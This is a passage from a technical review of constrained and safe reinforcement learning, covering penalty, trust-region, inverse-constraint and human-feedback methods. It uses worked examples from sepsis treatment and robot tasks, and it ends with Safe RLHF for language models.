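Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25. CSPO's average cost ended below the limit in all nine. In PointGoal, where a robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards, CSPO had a return of 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, against 21.8 at a cost of 22.0 for an ordinary Lagrangian method. In HalfCheetah, one of the running tasks, a method called FOCOPS had a return of 2,871 at a cost of 20.3, against 2,008 for CSPO, although the paper describes CSPO's returns on the running tasks as consistently the best. CSPO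 also has a coefficient, α, that has to be chosen, and they set it to 0.85 for the running tasks and 0.3 for navigation.

### Penalising only the excess

A designer can also make the penalty depend on the distance to the limit, x = J_c − d, instead of the cost itself. This distance is positive when the policy breaks the limit. Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical methods of this kind from their criticism.

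P3O (2022) applies a penalty only when the policy's cost exceeds the limit, equal to a coefficient times the excess. IPO (2020) uses a *logarithmic barrier*, a penalty that grows without bound as the cost approaches the limit from below. IPO needs a starting policy that already meets the limit, because the logarithm is undefined beyond it.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) propose IP3O in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. IP3O gives the agent a small bonus for staying inside the limit, which changes smoothly into a penalty outside it. This term is a coefficient η multiplied by a function called CELU, which equals x when x is positive and α(exp(x/α) − 1) when it is negative. With α = 1, the bonus is 0.63η at 1 unit inside the limit (x = −1) and 0.95η at 3 units inside (x = −3). Because the bonus levels off, the agent gains little by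 staying far inside the limit. Hazra and colleagues criticise earlier barriers for acting only after a violation, which is true of P3O, but a logarithmic barrier acts before one.

In the one-state example these choices lead to quite different policies:

| What training subtracts from the reward | Best share of A |
|---|---|
| 1.2 × cost | 0% |
| 1.2 × excess over 0.3, or nothing below it (as in P3O) | 30% |
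| Logarithmic barrier, −(1/20) log(0.3 − cost) | 25% |
| 1.2 × CELU with α = 1 (as in IP3O) | 12% |
| 1.2 × CELU with α = 0.1 | 28% |

Penalizing only the cost above the limit solves the example with any coefficient above 1, because the penalty has a kink at the limit. P3O's practical weakness is that the coefficient must be large enough, and Belouadah and colleagues note that a large one magnifies errors in the estimated gradients.

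The two IP3O rows conflict with a theorem by Hazra and colleagues, which states that the method gives the constrained solution whenever η is at least as large as the true multiplier. The true multiplier here is 1, yet the best share of A is 0.3 − α ln η, which reaches zero at an η of about 1.35 when α = 1. The bonus for staying inside the limit affects the agent's choices, so a larger coefficient makes the agent more cautious than the limit requires. A designer may want that margin, but it makes the policy depend on the coefficient again.

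### Limiting the size of each step

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to keep every update within the limit. It uses the *advantage* of an action, which is how much more reward or cost the action leads to than the current policy's average in the same state. At each update CPO solves a small constrained problem:

- maximise the expected reward advantage of the new policy
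- keep the old policy's cost, plus the predicted change in cost, at or below d
- keep the new policy within a set distance φ of the old one, the *trust region*.

The trust region is necessary because the predictions come from states that the old policy visited. A very different policy would visit other states, where the predictions could be badly wrong.

Even with exact advantages, the new policy can break the limit. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) give a worst-case bound for their own method in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. Without the term their method adds, the cost can exceed the limit by as much as √(2φ)γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With γ = 0.99 and φ = 0.01, this is about 1,400ε. An ε of 0.01 would therefore allow an excess of 14, compared with the usual benchmark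 limit of 25.

Actual violations are smaller but still common. In Belouadah and colleagues' comparison, CPO finished with an average cost of 26.9 on PointGoal and 33.3 on CarButton. Each CPO update also takes a lot of computation because it uses a large matrix of second derivatives.

### When the agent underestimates the cost

Every method described so far relies on an estimate of future cost, and Gao and colleagues argue that these estimates tend to be too low. Suppose two actions both lead to a true future cost of 10, and each estimate is independently 8 or 12 with equal probability. An agent trying to reduce cost picks the action with the lower estimate. At least one estimate is 8 in three cases out of four, so the chosen estimate averages 9, even though each estimate averages 10 on its own. The agent then uses the chosen estimate to estimate the cost of earlier states.

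Gao and colleagues compared estimated costs with averages over 1,000 simulated episodes and found that both CPO and a PID Lagrangian method consistently underestimated them. Underestimation is dangerous because it can lead the policy to favor high-reward states whose true costs are higher than estimated.

The MICE method keeps a memory of unsafe states from recent experience and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It compresses each state to a shorter list of numbers and finds the ten nearest unsafe states in memory. Each neighbour at distance l contributes 0.001/(l² + 0.001), and the extra cost is the square root of the sum. An exact match contributes 1, while a neighbour at distance 0.1 contributes about 0.09. MICE then normalises the result and multiplies it by a factor β, which rises when the estimates are too low and falls when they are too high.

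On eight simulated tasks with six random seeds each, MICE broke the limit much less often than the comparison methods, with similar or better returns. Gao and colleagues also replaced the memory-based cost with constants of 3, 5 and 15. Performance fell, and the constant 5 led to more violations than 3, so simply inflating the estimate everywhere doesn't explain the improvement.

Adjusting β is difficult for sepsis because it requires the true cost of the current policy. Gao and colleagues measure that cost by running the policy, which researchers working from hospital records can't do. The memory is easier to transfer. Gao and colleagues suggest building it from recorded data when new unsafe experience is too difficult to collect.

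### How large must the penalty on an unsafe end state be?

Some states are so bad that the agent should never visit them. If the agent can never leave such a state, we can calculate a penalty that is large enough.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, turn a cost into a penalty that the policy obeys in deterministic environments. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there forever and receives −C at every step. A state is *irrecoverable* if it is not yet unsafe but the agent can no longer avoid reaching an unsafe one, as when a car hasn't hit a pedestrian but is too close to stop. H is the maximum number of steps between entering an irrecoverable state and reaching an unsafe one. For the car, H is at most the time it needs to stop.

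H matters because the agent can go on collecting reward after harm has become inevitable. Suppose every ordinary reward lies between r_min and r_max. An action that makes harm inevitable earns at most r_max for H steps and −C at every step after that, for a discounted total of

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ)

A safe action allows the agent to stay safe forever, which is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ). Safe actions always win if the first total is below the second. Solving for C gives

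C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 per step when H is 10 and 1.73 when H is 100. The threshold rises with H because discounting shrinks the penalty more the longer it is delayed.

These numbers look small because the agent receives the penalty C at every step forever. The discounted total is C/(1 − γ), or about 10.6 for H = 10 and 173 for H = 100. If a program ends the episode on entry to the unsafe state and applies the penalty once, that penalty has to equal the total. A sepsis stay of at most 18 steps also needs the total applied all at once, because no steps remain after a patient dies in the last window.

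The required penalty also depends on the range of the reward. If ordinary rewards lie between −1 and 0, C must exceed 1.11 even when H is only 10. With a smaller penalty, an agent facing a long run of poor rewards could do better by entering the unsafe state. This applies to a penalty on death, because rewards based on organ-failure scores are often negative.

Thomas and colleagues turned the result into an algorithm that predicts ten steps ahead with learned models of the environment. On four simulated robots, it had far fewer safety violations than several methods that don't predict ahead, and its returns were similar. Their proof assumes the agent plans for the worst next state its models predict. In the experiments they used the average prediction because planning for the worst was too cautious, so the proof doesn't cover the algorithm they tested.

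### Is a separate cost needed at all?

A separate cost and limit may be unnecessary if a large enough penalty in the reward keeps the agent safe. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) argue for this view in *ROSARL*, noting that a cost function can be as hard to write as a reward and that constrained methods often break their limits in practice. They instead look for the smallest penalty in the reward that makes the agent as safe as possible.

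They extend the calculation to environments with chance, where even the best policy may sometimes fail. Their *Minmax penalty* is the lower of R_MIN and (R_MIN − R_MAX) × D/κ, where R_MIN and R_MAX are the smallest and largest ordinary rewards. D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode. κ, which they call controllability, is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely. (We have to read this as the smallest non-zero difference, or κ would be zero whenever two routes were equally safe.)

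For example, suppose each step earns a reward of −1, an unsafe end is one step away and the safe goal is two steps away. D is 2 and κ is 1, so the Minmax penalty is −2. The safe route also earns −2, so any unsafe reward below −2 makes the safe route the better choice. If chance makes the two routes closer in safety, κ falls and the required penalty grows.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that any penalty harsher than this gives a safe policy. They also claim that any milder penalty gives an unsafe one, which can't be true in general. If the safe goal were closer than the unsafe end, the agent would go to the safe goal without any penalty. In a test on a small chain of states, they found safe policies with a milder penalty when κ was close to zero. The formula is best understood as giving a penalty that is large enough, not the smallest that works.

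Computing D and κ would require knowledge of every policy, so the program uses a rough substitute, the lowest value estimate it has seen minus the highest. The experiments covered three environments:

- **Lava Gridworld.** The agent earned 1 for reaching a goal and lost 0.1 per step, and a quarter of its actions were replaced by random ones. Over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes, small fixed penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty was a good compromise, and it grew when the researchers made the environment more random.
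- **PointGoal1-Hard.** A simulated robot had to reach goals, and any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Over 10 runs with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the standard algorithm TRPO, a Lagrangian version of it and CPO all kept fairly high failure rates. TRPO with the learned penalty failed far less often but earned lower returns.
- **Pillar.** The robot had to steer around one large hazard. Over 5 runs at each noise level, the failure rate barely changed with the amount of noise.

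The PointGoal comparison is less favourable to ROSARL than it looks. The researchers set the constrained methods' cost limit to 0, which they report was the best setting they found. A cost that is never negative can't be strictly below 0, so no policy satisfies Slater's condition and the zero-gap theorem doesn't apply. The multiplier can also never fall, because the measured cost is never below the limit. The experiment shows that these methods do badly when the target is no collisions, but it doesn't test them with a limit that allows some cost.

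ROSARL also needs someone to mark which states are unsafe, which amounts to writing a cost of 0 or 1, but no one has to set a limit on that cost or choose a penalty coefficient. It applies only to unsafe states that end the episode, such as death, so it doesn't cover an hour of low blood pressure. It treats all the unsafe states it covers as equally bad.

The case for explicit limits is strongest when some cost is acceptable. In the one-state example, no fixed penalty on the cost makes 30% the unique best choice. Ramirez and colleagues also argue that limits improve accountability, because relaxing a limit visibly changes the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes it just as much but can pass for routine tuning. They accept that penalties suit soft preferences and that a model can meet a constraint on its training data but violate it on new data.

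I would use a terminal penalty for an outcome that should be as rare as possible and a limit for a cost that the hospital will tolerate in some amount. A sepsis agent could have both.

### Putting safety strictly first

A designer who thinks no amount of reward could justify any extra risk can use a *lexicographic* order, in which the agent compares policies on safety first and uses reward only to break ties. In the one-state example, with cost as the measure of safety, the agent always plays B.

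Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, describe a safety preference that no single reward can express. Their "Safety First" axiom requires that a gamble with any chance, however small, of one infinitely bad outcome be worse than any gamble with no chance of it. If disaster instead has a finite penalty P, and the safe outcomes differ in value by 1, an agent will accept a probability of disaster below roughly 1/P to get the better one.

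This is consistent with ROSARL, which achieves maximum safety with one finite reward because it works in a fixed environment. The smallest change in risk that the agent can choose there is κ, so a penalty proportional to 1/κ is large enough. The axiom covers arbitrarily small risks, which is like letting κ shrink to zero, so the required penalty grows without bound.

Strict priority is a poor fit for most costs in sepsis. If avoiding low blood pressure came first, the agent would accept any amount of organ damage from vasopressors to shorten the expected time below 65 mmHg by one second. Some versions of the method let the first priority fall slightly short of its best value to improve the second, and this slack works much like a limit.

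### Limits on the average, on every case and on the tail

Suppose an episode now consists of ten choices between A and B, with an allowance of 3 units of cost. Three different policies use exactly that allowance on average:

| Policy | Average cost | Episodes above 3 | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play A with probability 0.3 at each step | 3 | 35% | 5.6 |
| Always play A in 30% of episodes, always B in the rest | 3 | 30% | 10 |
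| Play A three times, then B | 3 | 0% | 3 |

A standard CMDP limits expected cost, and all three policies meet that limit. A *chance constraint* limits the share of episodes that go over the allowance. If that share had to be below 5%, only the last policy would pass. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, shown in the last column for the worst 10%. Unlike a chance constraint, it depends on how high the costs are in the worst cases. The first two policies differ clearly in CVaR, whereas the second looks slightly safer when judged by the share of episodes over the allowance.

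An *almost-sure* limit requires every episode to stay within the allowance, apart from events with probability zero. A stricter rule forbids any cost in any state, and only B satisfies it here. In sepsis that rule is often impossible to meet, because some patients arrive with a blood pressure already below 65.

The last policy in the table needs a count of how many times it has played A. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the agent's state and penalises the reward when that cost exceeds the allowance. The same method handles chance constraints and limits on expected cost or CVaR. Because the state includes the exact cost so far, training can also identify which actions caused a violation.

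Sootla and colleagues handled cost limits that must hold with probability 1 by setting the reward to minus infinity once the allowance has run out, according to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026). That paper uses a bounded penalty instead, because its proofs require finite values.

A sepsis agent could track the hours each patient has already spent below 65 and become more cautious as the allowance runs down. Treatment would then depend only on the patient's own history, unlike with a multiplier carried over between patients. Checking a tail limit would still take a lot of data, because the worst 1% of the 6,275 patients in Fang and colleagues' validation set is about 63 people.

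## How is a cost learned when nobody can write it down?

Someone has to supply a cost before an algorithm can enforce it, but sometimes nobody can write one down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the example of merging onto a highway, where the right constraints depend on traffic, road conditions and weather. Experienced drivers merge safely but can't express those constraints as a formula. A doctor choosing a vasopressor dose has much the same problem.

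A program can still learn a cost by studying what experts do, or by asking people to judge what an agent has done.

### A high-reward path that experts avoid

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers a cost from expert behaviour, given a known reward. If experts want the reward but pass up a path that earns more of it, they are probably avoiding a cost that the reward leaves out.

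Suppose ten clinicians can each raise a patient's vasopressor dose quickly, for a return of 3, or slowly, for a return of 1, and all ten choose the slow plan. To use these choices as evidence, ICRL needs a model of how experts choose. The usual one is the *maximum-entropy* model, in which the probability of a trajectory τ (a full sequence of states and actions) is proportional to the exponential of its return R(τ). Experts are then more likely to choose trajectories with higher returns, but they sometimes choose worse ones.

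Scobee and Sastry added constraints to this model in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020). With a feasibility term ζ(τ), which is 1 for an allowed trajectory and 0 for a forbidden one, the model becomes

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) ζ(τ) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R) ζ over all trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The likelihood of a set of demonstrations is the product of their probabilities. Forbidding a trajectory that no expert took makes Z smaller, so every demonstration becomes more likely. Forbidding one that an expert did take makes the likelihood zero.

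If both plans are allowed, the model expects clinicians to choose the fast one 88% of the time. The probability that all ten choose the slow one is then about 6 in 10 billion. If the fast plan is forbidden, the probability is 1. The strength of this evidence depends on how attractive the avoided plan was:

| Return of the avoided plan, compared with the chosen one | How many times likelier a ban makes the ten choices |
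|---|---|
| 2 higher | 1.7 billion |
| Equal | 1,024 |
| 3 lower | 1.6 |

In the middle row, two doses lead to equally good SOFA scores, but one raises lactate. If clinicians consistently choose the other dose, ICRL can learn a cost that the SOFA reward omits. The last row shows that ICRL learns almost nothing about dangers that the reward already discourages. This does little harm as long as the agent keeps the same reward, because the agent will usually avoid those dangers too.

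Scobee and Sastry's algorithm works through a list of candidate constraints. It repeatedly adds the one that rules out the most probability without ruling out a demonstration. Malik and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The network gives each state and action a feasibility between 0 and 1, and a trajectory's feasibility is the product over its steps. Differentiating the log-likelihood gives the update:

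change in ζ ∝ (average of ∇log ζ over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇log ζ over the current policy's trajectories)

The current policy is trained to maximize reward under the constraints learned so far. The program lowers feasibility and raises cost wherever this policy goes more often than the experts do. The program then retrains the policy under the new cost and repeats the comparison.

In the example, the experts never take the fast plan and the policy takes it 88% of the time, so the update lowers log ζ for that plan by 0.88 times the step size. With a step size of 1, the plan's feasibility ζ drops from 1 to 0.41, and the policy then takes the plan 75% of the time. After another step, ζ is 0.20 and the policy takes the plan 59% of the time.

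Real clinicians disagree. Suppose two of the ten choose the fast plan. The updates stop when the policy also chooses it 20% of the time, which happens at a feasibility of 0.034. If the cost is 1 minus the feasibility, the plan has a cost of 0.97 out of 1, even though one clinician in five chose it. The cost is this high because the model predicted that almost everyone would take the fast plan. The cost therefore measures how far behaviour departs from what the reward predicts, and only indirectly how dangerous the plan is.

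### Learning the cost from hospital records

The update needs trajectories from a reward-seeking policy, which normally come from letting an agent act. Fang and colleagues can't do that with patients, so they train a generative world model on the hospital records to predict how a patient's stay is likely to continue from its history. They use the model to simulate unsafe sequences of treatment, which replace the policy's trajectories in the update. The clinicians' decisions serve as the demonstrations.

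Fang and colleagues compute the cost with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and call their method the Constraint Transformer. Its input includes the treatment history as well as the current window, because an abrupt change of dose doesn't show up in a single window. Its attention is causal, so the cost of a window can't depend on later windows. A further layer weights the windows, so that a few critical ones can account for most of the cost.

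Once the cost is learned, the remaining problem is constrained learning from recorded data. The policy learner that gave the best results comes from *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023). It treats decision-making as sequence prediction, training a network to predict the next action from the history, the reward still to come and the cost still to come. After training, a user sets targets for both reward and cost, and can change them without retraining if the balance between reward and safety looks wrong.

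Fang and colleagues compare their method with DDPG, a standard algorithm for choosing actions on a continuous scale, such as drug doses. The Constrained Decision Transformer with the learned cost recommended no unsafe doses. However, most of the improvement over DDPG appeared even without the learned cost, so changing the policy learner contributed more than adding the learned cost.

The absence of unsafe doses is also less impressive because the policy never recommended more than 0.11 µg/kg/min of vasopressor. That limit rules out excessive doses, but it also rules out giving 0.3 to a patient in deep shock who needs it. A fixed cap at 0.11 would have prevented unsafe doses equally well without any learning. The results would show that the cost had captured *when* a high dose is dangerous only if the policy gave high doses to some patients and withheld them from others.

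Fang and colleagues also estimate that mortality would be lower under their policies. No patient was treated under these policies, so the estimate relies on records of patients whose clinicians chose the treatments themselves.

The simulated sequences can also distort the learned cost, because the update raises the cost of whatever distinguishes them from the clinicians' decisions. Ideally that is dangerous treatment, but it could also be an artefact of the world model, such as laboratory values that change too smoothly. The world model is also least reliable for treatments that clinicians rarely gave, which are the ones it has to simulate here. Sepsis has no true cost to check the result against, so Fang and colleagues use MAP and NEWS2 instead.

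### Several costs fit the same behaviour

Better simulation would not settle which cost the clinicians were respecting. Suppose the fast plan reaches a high peak dose in one large jump, while the slow plan stays low throughout. Either a ban on high doses or a ban on large jumps would fully explain why the clinicians chose the slow plan. Malik and colleagues add a term that favours fewer constraints, but it can't separate these explanations because each uses only one. For a patient who needs a high dose and could reach it gradually, a ban on high doses would rule out the treatment, while a ban on large jumps would allow it.

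More demonstrations of the same kind don't help, because both explanations predict them equally well. Telling the explanations apart would require a demonstration in which a clinician raises a dose slowly to a high level, or makes a large jump between two low doses.

The scale of the cost is also arbitrary, because doubling both the cost and the cost limit leaves the set of permitted policies unchanged. In the soft version, the fitted cost also depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling the reward would increase the fast plan's advantage from 2 to 4. The cost that fits two fast choices out of ten would then rise from 0.97 to 0.995, even though the clinicians' choices had not changed.

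An avoided action isn't always unsafe. Clinicians may avoid a treatment because it is expensive, takes too much of a nurse's time, or has gone out of fashion. The MIMIC-III records come from a single Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, so a cost learned from them includes that hospital's habits in those years. A change in circumstances can sometimes show which reason applies. If clinicians start using a drug when its price falls, they probably weren't avoiding it for safety. The outcomes of patients who received a rare treatment are harder to interpret, because clinicians may have reserved it for the sickest.

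ICRL also assumes that the experts want the reward that the researchers wrote down. SOFA adds points for vasopressors, so a SOFA reward discourages them, yet clinicians give them to keep patients alive. Because the clinicians accept a lower reward, an algorithm trained on their decisions could learn a cost on withholding the drug. That would be a useful correction, but the learned cost can reflect any difference between the clinicians' aims and the SOFA reward, even one unrelated to safety.

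The cost may not need to be separate from the reward. In the maximum-entropy model, exp(R) ζ equals exp(R + log ζ), so a feasibility ζ above zero has the same effect as adding log ζ to the reward. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare ICRL, which learns a separate cost, with learning a correction to the reward. ICRL is a three-level optimisation, with an outer search for the cost and an inner constrained learning problem that must find both a multiplier and a policy. Learning a correction to the reward is simpler, and they prove that it needs less data. However, the corrected reward may no longer guarantee a safe policy in a new environment.

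In the vasopressor example, a feasibility of 0.034 amounts to a correction of −3.4, which lowers the fast plan's return from 3 to −0.4 and makes the slow plan, at 1, the better choice. Suppose the slow plan's return is −4 in another hospital. An agent with the corrected reward would switch to the fast plan there, because the correction was only just large enough for the hospital where the program learned it. An agent that treats the fast plan as forbidden would still avoid it. Yue and colleagues find that transferring constraints largely avoids this problem.

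Refusing the fast plan is right only if the plan is unsafe. If the clinicians avoided it because the first hospital had too few nurses, transferring the ban needlessly restricts a hospital that has enough. The case for learning a separate constraint is therefore strongest when there is independent reason to believe the experts were avoiding danger.

### Asking people about side effects

People can judge an agent's behaviour directly, so there is less need to guess why experts avoid something. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) studies an agent that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its model contains everything relevant to speed but nothing about a rug in its path, so it pushes the box over the rug and dirties the rug. The dirt is a *negative side effect*, an undesirable effect that the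 agent's model leaves out.

The agent collects feedback about such effects and trains a model to predict their severity in states without feedback. It then replans, treating the predicted severity as a cost.

The agent follows a lexicographic order with slack that puts its task ahead of safety. The slack is how far the agent may fall short of its best task performance to reduce side effects. If the quickest route takes 10 minutes and the slack is 5 minutes, the agent will accept a 14-minute route around the rug. If the only route around the rug takes 100 minutes, the agent will cross the rug, which its owner may well prefer.

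This slack reverses the roles that reward and cost play under a cost limit. It fixes how much reward the agent may give up, and the agent then minimises cost. In the one-state example, where A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 and B has neither, a slack of 0.7 lets the agent cut its use of A to 30%, the same policy as under a cost limit of 0.3.

A cost limit and slack have different effects when conditions change. Suppose both actions become riskier and their costs rise by 0.2. Under the limit, the agent has to cut its use of A to 10%, which protects safety at the expense of the task. With slack, it still plays A 30% of the time, which protects the task but raises its average cost to 0.5.

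For this reason, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) calls the slack method unsuitable for safety-critical effects. The method works for dirt on a rug, but a sepsis agent that used it would put the SOFA score ahead of every danger that the score misses. For milder effects, the paper describes an advantage of learning a separate cost, which is that the tested reward stays unchanged. Redesigning the reward can make the agent worse at its task or create new risks, so the designers have to test the whole system again, possibly after taking it out of service.

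For some side effects, a person can change the surroundings instead. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this *environment shaping*, and it can remove effects that no policy could avoid. If every route crosses the rug, for example, the owner can cover it.

### What a program concludes from an answer

The learned cost depends on how the program asks. In earlier experiments, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, found that different kinds of feedback introduce different biases. The formats in Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, show where such biases can come from:

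| Format | What the person does | What the program concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts or rejects an action | A rejected action is unacceptable |
| Correction | Steps in and replaces the agent's action | Every other action in that state is unacceptable |
| Ranking | Picks the safer of two actions | The other action is unacceptable |
| Demonstration | Shows a safe action | The agent's planned action is unacceptable if it differs |
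| Gaze | Looks at part of the scene | An action that leads elsewhere is unacceptable |

Several of these conclusions go beyond what the person meant. As in ICRL, an action that someone didn't choose ends up looking unsafe. If both actions in a ranking are safe, the person picks one at random, and the program still marks the other as unacceptable. If a clinician makes a correction by choosing one of 25 possible combinations of fluid and vasopressor, the program would mark the other 24 as unacceptable, including some that the clinician would have been happy with.

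Anand and Saisubramanian assign a cost of 0 to actions without side effects, 5 to actions with mild ones and 10 to actions with severe ones. If a person labels an action unacceptable without stating its severity, the program treats it as severe. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then predicts labels for states that nobody has judged.

Their method chooses which states to ask a person about and which question format to use. It groups similar states into clusters and asks more about the clusters where recent answers differed most from its predictions. It chooses a format based on how informative the format has been, how much effort it demands and how likely the person is to answer. It also gives a bonus to formats it has rarely used, so it keeps trying them.

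In four simulated tasks, this method caused a similar number of side effects to the alternatives, or fewer. Corrections were the most effective single format but required constant supervision. Combining formats usually helped, though the best order varied by task. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in a box-pushing task, and after them in a task where a robot had to avoid breaking vases.

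Safety worsened task performance when side effects were unavoidable. In the vase task, the method's average cost of reaching the goal was 63.0, compared with 36.0 for an agent that ignored the vases and 54.5 for one that knew the true cost. The 75% increase over the agent that ignored the vases is hard to reconcile with Anand and Saisubramanian's conclusion that the method doesn't substantially affect the task. They use fixed, equal weights for the task and the side effects here, without a slack to limit the loss in task performance.

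They also assume that feedback is immediate and accurate. They simulated the answers in three of the tasks and used recorded human play and gaze in the fourth, an Atari game. The experiments therefore don't show how well the method works when the person giving feedback is tired or inconsistent.

### One label for a whole episode

Judging every action separately takes a lot of time. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) has an evaluator label whole stretches of behaviour instead. After the evaluator watches an episode, the program divides it into segments, and the evaluator marks a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. The program then has to work out which states made a segment unsafe.

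Let p(s, a) be the estimated probability that action a in state s is safe. A segment is safe only if every step in it is, so its probability of being safe is the product of the p values. For long segments this product is close to zero even when each step looks safe, which makes training unstable. If p is 0.99 at every step, for example, the product is 0.83 over 18 steps but 0.00004 over 1,000.

Chirra and colleagues therefore replace the likelihood with a simpler *surrogate loss*. For an unsafe label, the surrogate replaces 1 − ∏p, the probability that at least one step is unsafe, with ∏(1 − p), the probability that every step is unsafe. In practice, each step gets its segment's label, and a classifier learns to predict these labels. They prove that the surrogate is never smaller than the original loss, so making it small also makes the original small.

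The best estimate under the surrogate loss is easy to calculate. If a state and action occur with frequency d_g in safe segments and d_b in unsafe ones, then

p = d_g / (d_g + d_b)

and the learned cost is 1 when p is below one half. A truly unsafe step never occurs in a safe segment, so its p is 0 and its cost is always 1. Safe steps can go wrong. Suppose that ventilated patients with stable blood pressure account for 30 windows in stays labelled safe and 50 in stays labelled unsafe. Then p is 30/80, or 0.375, and the program marks those windows as unsafe although nothing dangerous happened in them.

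When the labels are correct, the learned cost is never below the true cost, so any policy that meets the limit on the learned cost also meets it on the true cost. This guarantee requires a classifier that reaches the best estimate and feedback that covers every state and action. But if the evaluator overlooks the same danger in more than half of the segments where it occurs, p rises above one half and the program marks that danger as safe.

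Overestimating the cost can still cause problems in medicine. Clinicians give vasopressors to patients who are already in danger, so windows with the drug may occur mostly in stays labelled unsafe. The learned cost would then be high for the treatment as well as for the low blood pressure it treats. Giving the drug and withholding it would both incur a cost, and there might be no policy that meets the limit.

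Shorter segments reduce the problem, but only single-step segments are guaranteed to eliminate it. Chirra and colleagues had to use single-step labels in several experiments. In some tasks, this was because the robot touched small obstacles only briefly. In the driving tasks, an untrained agent drove so badly that every long segment would have been unsafe, leaving the classifier with no safe segments for comparison. The remaining tasks used one label per episode.

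To reduce the number of questions, the program shows the evaluator only episodes with enough states that are new to the feedback data. To identify new states, it converts each state into a short binary code, which similar states tend to share, and counts how often each code has appeared. Questions become rarer as training goes on because fewer states are new. In a comparison with other ways of choosing episodes, this method did better with about 1,950 questions than the alternatives did with 2,000.

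The results below compare using the learned cost with a Lagrangian method that was given the true cost. For tasks with a strict rule, the violation rate is the percentage of steps that break it. The other tasks have a cost limit.

| Task | True cost known (best run) | Learned cost (average of six runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Point Circle, label per episode | Return 45.3, violations 0.4% | Return 36.4, violations 1.9% |
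| Car Circle, label per episode | Return 14.3, violations 0.8% | Return 9.4, violations 0.5% |
| Point Goal, label per step, limit 40 | Return 26.2, cost 34.2 | Return 24.7, cost 35.1 |
| Car Push, label per step, limit 35 | Return 3.1, cost 20.5 | Return 1.5, cost 27.7 |

The comparison sets the learned cost's average against a best run, so the true gap is probably smaller. In Car Circle, the cost seems to be overestimated, because the agent is safe but gives up a third of the return. Chirra and colleagues raised the cost limit there to compensate, and the returns improved. But the guarantee no longer holds if the increase is larger than the overestimate, and nobody knows the size of the overestimate in advance.

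They also reused a cost learned with a simple robot to train a four-legged one from scratch. In the Circle task, the four-legged robot had a return of 2.0 and a violation rate of 0.2%, compared with 2.7 and 0.6% when it trained on the true cost. To make this possible, they had left the first robot's speed and acceleration out of the cost, so it depended only on the surroundings. A designer who makes such a choice rules out some competing explanations of the labels, which ICRL can't do from behaviour alone.

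A script with access to the true cost generated all the labels in these experiments. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback is noisier and that tests with real people are still needed.

### Separate reward and cost models for language models

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) did use human judgements, applying the same division to language models. Annotators compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model, while the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels trained a cost model. Comparisons alone reveal only differences in cost. Adding 10 to every cost would leave every comparison unchanged, so a limit of zero would mean nothing. The labels fix the zero point because training pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of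 safe answers below it. The researchers then trained the language model with a Lagrange multiplier on the cost. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers to test prompts had fallen from 53% to about 2%.

Later work has concentrated on the limit, which applies to the average cost over all prompts. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can meet such a limit by being overly cautious on some prompts and unsafe on others. Its method penalises violations on each prompt separately, so that very safe answers elsewhere can't offset them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses the uncertainty in the measured average. Its method trains the model against a pessimistic limit, then tests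 it on separate data and accepts it only if an upper confidence bound on its cost is low enough. The bound applies to the cost model's scores, so the test can't detect a kind of harm that the annotators never labelled.

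## What if the agent cannot observe the unsafe variable either?

A penalty on lactate works partly because the agent observes lactate. If the unsafe variable is missing from the agent's input, no penalty can enable the agent to distinguish two patients who differ only in that variable.

The formal version of this problem is the *constrained partially observable Markov decision process*. The environment has a true state s, but the agent receives only an observation that depends on s, such as a camera image. It has to base each action on its history h, which is all its observations and actions so far. The reward and the cost still depend on the true state, and the problem is otherwise an ordinary CMDP.

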